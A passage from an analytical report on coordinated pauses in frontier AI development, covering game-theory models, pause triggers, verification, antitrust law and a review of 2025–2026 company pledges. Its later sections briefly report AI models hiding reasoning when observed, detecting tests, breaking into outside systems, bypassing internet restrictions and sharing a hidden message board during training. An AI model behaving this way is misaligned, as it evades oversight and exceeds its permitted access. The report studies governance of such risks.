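- If λ is higher still, racing is no longer stable and keeping pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, meaning safety research moves at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. In the middle case, each company can deter the other from cheating by threatening to race forever if it does.

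That threat is weaker when companies hide their best models, because a company whose progress becomes visible only at release can build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle case, a long enough delay in seeing a rival's progress destroys the agreement. Secrecy can therefore turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The paper suggests embedded evaluators as a remedy.

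Self-interest can restrain the companies in this model only so far, because they care only about profits. A 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster is ten times HSE's upper limit for the public but would barely reduce a company's expected profits. Companies might therefore restrain themselves when the danger is extreme and still race at a level of risk that no regulator would accept. A designer should plan for a prisoner's dilemma, because an agreement with enforcement works whether or not the companies trust each other, while one that relies on trust fails if they don't.

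### What sets the pause off

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The simplest trigger is a date. Nobody can dispute that it has arrived, but it has no connection to danger, and companies could rush out their largest models just before the deadline.

A limit on computing power is nearly as clear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical threshold. A fixed threshold would become less strict as training methods improved. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a run at the threshold could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start.

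A capability, such as being able to automate AI research, is closer to the danger, but companies can disagree about whether a model has it. A failed evaluation is more specific because the parties can agree on the test in advance. But it is only as good as the test, and models may recognise when they are being tested.

A competitor's action triggers a competitor-contingent commitment. Anthropic, for example, has said it expects it would slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. To avoid this, they need a common starting date, or an outside body that announces the start of the pause for everyone once enough companies have signed.

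### What stops

Outsiders can easily check that a company has stopped releasing models. But if it continues training, it can build a hidden lead by using stronger models internally. A ban on large training runs deals with more of the problem, though researchers could still discover better methods and use them when the ban ended.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on capability research, including research that would make an agreement harder to police, such as methods for training a model across many separate sites. Companies could keep selling access to existing models during the pause, which would make it cheaper and so easier to accept but leave the risks of those models in place. Companies' internal use of their models is the hardest activity to restrict, and it matters most once AI does much of the research.

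Safety research should continue during the pause, because otherwise the pause only postpones the danger. Gan also finds that an agreement lasts longer when both countries verifiably keep up their safety research, because each gains more from cooperating and less from cheating.

### Who has to join

Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Including more developers leaves fewer dangerous ones outside the agreement, but it also means more companies could wreck it. If each party is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is 77% with five parties and 46% with 15.

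Who is on the list should depend on how long the pause is. A developer that would need three years to catch up doesn't have to join a one-year pause. The size of a developer's lag can be a poor guide to its catch-up time. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because most of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

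### How anyone checks

Most verification proposals start with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, identify their type, and exclude sites too small for a large training run. Developers could undermine this approach by distributing training across many small sites. Switching off large sites would be expensive, so inspectors also need a way to tell permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, from forbidden training.

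Research is harder to inspect than training. At present, scientists need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors know roughly where to look. That will become less true as AI automates research.

Anthropic compares the problem with arms control and finds it harder because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continues could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that such systems took decades to build. Inspections can also reveal commercial or military secrets. Gan's model leaves out this risk and includes only the resources spent on monitoring.

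### How long it lasts and how it ends

Pauses get harder to sustain over time if the parties keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a party that cheats later needs less time to reach the frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below about 6.9 months, the burden of deterring cheating exceeds the benefit of cooperating, and the agreement is no longer sustainable.

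| Terms in Gan's example | How long cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both sides verifiably continue safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not sustainable from the start |

These illustrations rest on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But they raise a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. An obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as training, since growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

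The pause can end on a date, on a vote, when someone cheats, or when the parties have enough evidence of safety. A fixed date is predictable but might come before there is enough evidence. An evidence test protects the public better, but companies may refuse to sign because they fear it will never be met.

The parties also need rules for what happens after the pause. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates programming to AI that beats human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. After a two-year pause in which computing power keeps growing, it takes about six and a half months. Without a speed limit after the pause, a company could therefore have only about a third of the original time to study each new level of capability.

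### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pause that starts with a failed test. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, their paper, *Coordinated pausing*, has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and adjusting it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
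3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Pausing all developers of similar models when one model fails a test answers most of the design questions. It also reduces the incentive to rush ahead, because a developer that fails a test has to stop too. Developers that haven't yet built anything dangerous get a warning. But "similar" needs a definition, or companies will argue that their own models are different. And since one failure halts everybody, the whole industry would have an interest in easy tests.

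Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of such a pause, which differ in what binds the developers. Felstead examined each under American antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrain trade.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High |
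| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one developer's failure still stops the others |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

### Whether competition law allows it

American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as automatically illegal, without considering the reasons for them, though they weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements between competitors. A joint promise not to develop or release products closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

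A safety argument may not help even if a court is willing to hear it. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that prevents catastrophes. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and separate suits by state governments.

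In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on their pace, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

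Kanter is probably right about sharing test results or security warnings. Official guidance from 2014 already favours sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but as Mondaq notes, it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection. The legal uncertainty is greatest for the cooperation a pause requires.

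Regulators also have good reason to worry that the leading companies could use a pause to protect their position against newer rivals, or that an agreement on minimum safeguards could become an agreement not to exceed them. The European Union fined carmakers for this kind of agreement on emissions. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a specified threshold would avoid most of these problems, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

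### How a pause pledge fails

Some pledges contain a condition that can never be met. For example, a company may promise to stop once it has proof that every rival has stopped, even though nobody has built a system that could supply that proof. Such a promise commits the company to nothing in practice. A reader can test a pledge by asking what evidence would satisfy its condition and whether anyone could collect that evidence today. Anthropic's requirement of strong evidence about every relevant competitor comes close to failing this test.

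Some conditional pauses don't name a judge, so each company decides for itself whether the condition still holds. Suppose five companies each review a pause monthly for ten months, with an independent 1% chance per review of wrongly concluding that somebody has cheated. The chance that at least one of them leaves by mistake is about 39%. With a single judge of the same accuracy, the chance of a mistaken exit is about 10%. However, a judge chosen and paid by the companies might make errors that suit them.

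A pledge may also require so many parties that a single company's absence releases everyone. If a pause binds its members only while every company in the world with a large data centre takes part, a company years behind the frontier can end it by not taking part. A better pledge would release its members only if an outsider comes close enough to overtake them before they could respond.

A pause can also be too short for developers to gather the missing safety evidence. Six months may be enough to repair a security flaw but not to find out whether a new training method produces honest systems. If the parties know that a study will take two years but agree to stop for six months, they are agreeing to resume without its results.

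### When a pause reaches the bar

Gan's model can also show how much risk remains after a pause. Dangerous models already in use add risk every month, and training stronger ones adds risk with each gain in capability. A pause stops the training risk, while the risk from existing models continues but shrinks as safety research progresses. The table applies the model's equations to a pause that starts when AI can automate programming, followed by the same 18-month climb.

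| Length of pause | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% |
| 5 years | 3.4% |
| No end | 2.7% |

Gan took the 75% and 40% figures from the AI Futures Project, so the rest of the table is as speculative as they are. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and 25% as the lower end. The overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers. On these assumptions, even a permanent pause fails every absolute bar proposed for AI, because the models already in use are too dangerous. In the first year of the pause, they alone carry a risk of about 1.7%, which is about 170 times HSE's limit. To meet such a bar, developers would have to pause earlier, withdraw some of those models, or put far more effort into making them safe.

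A coordinated pause can meet an absolute safety standard only if it starts before existing systems violate the standard, and if nobody may resume until an independent judge accepts evidence that the next system will comply. If the pause ends on a fixed date, the parties may resume at any level of risk. If safety research slows as much as capability research, the parties reach the same danger later, though governments get more time to act.

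A pause can be worthwhile even if the remaining risk exceeds the absolute safety standard. In the table, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, more than anyone could plausibly expect from choosing one developer over another. But developers that resumed while the chance was still 40% could not claim to have acted safely just because they had all waited.

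## Judging the pause pledges and slowdowns of 2025 and 2026

No group of frontier developers has yet paused together. In 2025 and 2026 individual companies stopped some of their work for days or weeks, usually after something had gone wrong. Several executives said they would accept a wider slowdown if their rivals joined it. Any pause can be judged by what triggers it, who checks it, what the company gives up, and whether the company measures itself against a fixed standard or against its competitors.

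### One short delay and several promises

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, says he held the model back for testing while rivals were rushing to release theirs and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful. The delay was short, but he ordered it because of a suspected danger in the model itself, despite the commercial pressure to release.

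In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The London strikers asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if other major developers did the same.

In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race campaign asked every leading company to commit to a mutual pause, which meant stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), the campaigners did not protest at Google DeepMind because Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new scaling policy did not commit to a pause. Alexander thought the demand was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. Between a few dozen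 and a couple of hundred people attended, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Hassabis risked little by agreeing, because he wouldn't have to pause if a single company anywhere refused. His informal answer also doesn't bind Google if he leaves or changes his mind. The answer is still useful because it suggests that he objects to pausing alone, not to pausing itself.

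In early June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company had filed for its share sale three days earlier. Within a week of the paper, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web says topped every major benchmark. The release broke no promise, since no other developer had stopped, but it shows that Anthropic's conditional offer does very little to restrain the company.

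In November 2025, OpenAI said that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without proven methods for aligning and controlling them, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*. This standard is absolute because it doesn't depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI did not say what would count as proof.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared what their employers or colleagues would think.

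The letter's signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which opposes the idea. The article lists Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among the signatories. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the letter more cautiously, as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary.

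The Dossier objects that nobody could inspect Chinese developers, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. Verification is a serious problem, but the signatories asked for an international effort. A better criticism is that the letter asked a government to act but committed the signatories to nothing, so they could all carry on with their work. The letter's main effect was probably to make the subject respectable inside the companies. Two of the senior signatories, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published proposals for pacing later in the year.

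### The summer pauses

The attack on Hugging Face in July and Astra's skill at hacking led OpenAI to stop some of its work. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and, for two weeks, paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls the decision expensive and admirable, but is much more critical of what OpenAI did next.

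Outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company can use a pause to fix its security without answering a question like that. Under an absolute standard that puts the burden of proof on the developer, the testers' uncertainty would have been a reason to keep waiting.

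Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This is a very small conditional pause, with a much clearer condition than any in the companies' promises to one another.

Anthropic paused some training after its models broke into outside systems. In April, it had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Requiring teams to meet criteria is better than letting them return on a set date, but Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether its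 teams had met them. Axios concluded that neither company was stopping.

### September: a call to slow down, and another halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* says he attributed his increased worry to the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly agreed with him.

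His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to check but don't slow development. The executives who endorsed the essay had not agreed to any particular pace.

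OpenAI stopped again later that month, pausing training, evaluation and any use of outside tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press tied it to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but gave no figure.

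On 28 September it emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is probably the best example in either year of a developer holding itself to a fixed standard. A comparison with competitors would have favoured release, since Google announced a new frontier model two days later. But OpenAI gave up less than it seemed to, because it released GPT-6.1 Sol that same week and advertised it as nearly as good as Astra at a much lower price, as Zvi notes in *AI #188*.

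### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had already taken or was starting to take. The company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. Amodei said the pre-training delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

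Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the most detail on how the company is using the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it is also checking whether they make models harder to monitor.

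Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*. One day's trading can't show how much revenue the delay will cost, but it gives some reason to doubt that share prices will always fall when a developer is cautious.

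The most original step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research s times as fast and the company waits W days to use it, the next model arrives later by

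W(1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The 14-day wait delays Anthropic by about two days if the model speeds up research by a fifth. It would matter more in a runaway case. If a successor would take 180 days to build at the old speed, a model ten times as fast could finish it in 18 days. A 14-day wait would stretch that to 31 days, and a 90-day wait to 99.

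The wait also gives staff time to find problems before a model starts shaping its successors, though two weeks may not be enough. Zvi notes that OpenAI's models shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, and that the company discovered it only after the Hugging Face attack. Ending the wait when a model passed certain tests would offer more protection than waiting a fixed number of days.

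Anthropic started all of its delays without waiting for competitors, which is to its credit. But the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough to resume, and it could be satisfied with its progress without meeting a stated level of risk.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits would rise as safeguards improved and people's abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model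 does.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives each correct word a one in four chance on average (a geometric mean), its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely words. OpenAI has agreed to publish its scores over time, which is a concession because competitors can learn from them.

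Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It also reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

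Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but he wants the law to enforce the limits. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or deployment. OpenAI would leave the standards to an agreement between companies. Amodei's version is more likely to work, because the testers could stop a company that disagreed with them.

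### Whether anyone would want a pause that included everyone

In November Amodei still called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Only one of his reasons, the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, depends on some countries not pausing. Zvi therefore wants him to answer Alexander's question about a pause that included everyone. If Amodei would oppose even that, Zvi wants him to say that AI's benefits and his confidence in building it safely are enough reason to oppose it.

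Alexander had already made fun of this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes a pause that binds both the United States and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. The supporter suggests objections the opponent might have, such as that China would refuse or cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI, but the opponent never picks one. Amodei has at least named his reasons, but he hasn't said which of them would still apply under a universal agreement.

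His worry about authoritarian states is also weaker than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They learn from American models and published methods, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, while longer waits before public release might preserve the lead or widen it. A long unilateral pause could still lose the lead, but on these estimates the United States could slow down by months before it needed China's agreement.

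More broadly, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts but never argues that careful work can make AI safe. He agrees that operational care solves most problems with today's systems, but he sees no reason to think Anthropic could align much more capable ones, or would recognise in time that it couldn't and then stop. He also doubts that some of Amodei's proposed rules would be effective, because companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law while revealing little.

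Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is the most absolute pledge any AI company leader has made, because it doesn't mention competitors. But it takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind, and nobody outside the company can show that this has happened. The pledge would be worth much more if Amodei named the evidence that would change his mind.

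### The pledges and pauses compared

| Pledge or pause | Conditional on others? | Trigger | Who checks | Cost | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay, February 2025 | No | Staff warning about biological weapons | Anthropic | About a week | Its own danger threshold |
| Hassabis's answer on a mutual pause | Yes | Everyone else stops | Nobody | Nothing yet | Competitors |
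| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Yes | Rivals verifiably slow or stop | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Competitors |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Depends on governments | None set | Nobody | Little | Neither |
| OpenAI's summer pause | No | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking skill | OpenAI | Weeks of training | Its own security requirements |
| Anthropic's summer pause | No | Break-ins by its models | Anthropic | Some training, new features | Its own exit criteria |
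| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic no; OpenAI matched it | Fear of fast, unchecked progress | The evaluators, with partial access | Staff time, some secrecy | Neither |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Agents evading controls | OpenAI | "Real competitive cost" | Its own view of its safeguards |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI | A flagship release, partly replaced by Sol | A standard for the model's behaviour |
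| Anthropic's training delay, November | No | Higher internal standard | Anthropic | At least six weeks | That internal standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Each new frontier model | Anthropic | Days | A fixed period, not a risk level |
| OpenAI's "rather never build" pledge | No, but asks others to match | Loss of human control | Nobody | Nothing yet | A fixed principle without a number |
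| Amodei's promise to stop | No | Anthropic decides AI can't be safe | Nobody | Nothing yet | A fixed principle without a number |

Promises that depend on competitors have so far required no sacrifice, and every actual pause was unilateral. Irving's explanation is that a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its existing teams, whereas a conditional promise requires it to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing, which companies rarely do. Conditional promises are easier to get from companies, as campaigners often assume, but the record suggests they are harder to carry out.

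None of the standards in the last column is a probability of catastrophe, so they can't be used to show that a developer has met a bar like HSE's. Several are still fixed standards. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and its stated reason did not mention rivals' models. But no outsider can tell a company that it has not yet earned the right to resume.

### Releases after the pauses

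The summer pauses did not visibly slow model releases. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed within about a week. By 19 November, according to Zvi, Anthropic had added Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen. In the ten weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, the three companies released at least eight models. OpenAI was selling a new version of its flagship within eight weeks of shelving the previous one.

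Some of those models were nearly finished when Amodei wrote, so the count doesn't prove that his call had no effect. Anthropic's hold on general releases is too recent to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models* quotes Amodei as saying that its setbacks in launching models have led to "costly delays". The delays could become costlier, because Google's Neon was only four points behind Fable 5.2 on one capability index in November, and customers who want something newer can get it elsewhere.

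Release counts are also an imperfect measure of how fast a company is moving, because developers use their newest models internally too. Anthropic's delay of the full internal deployment of a frontier model therefore probably slows its research more than its pause on public releases does.
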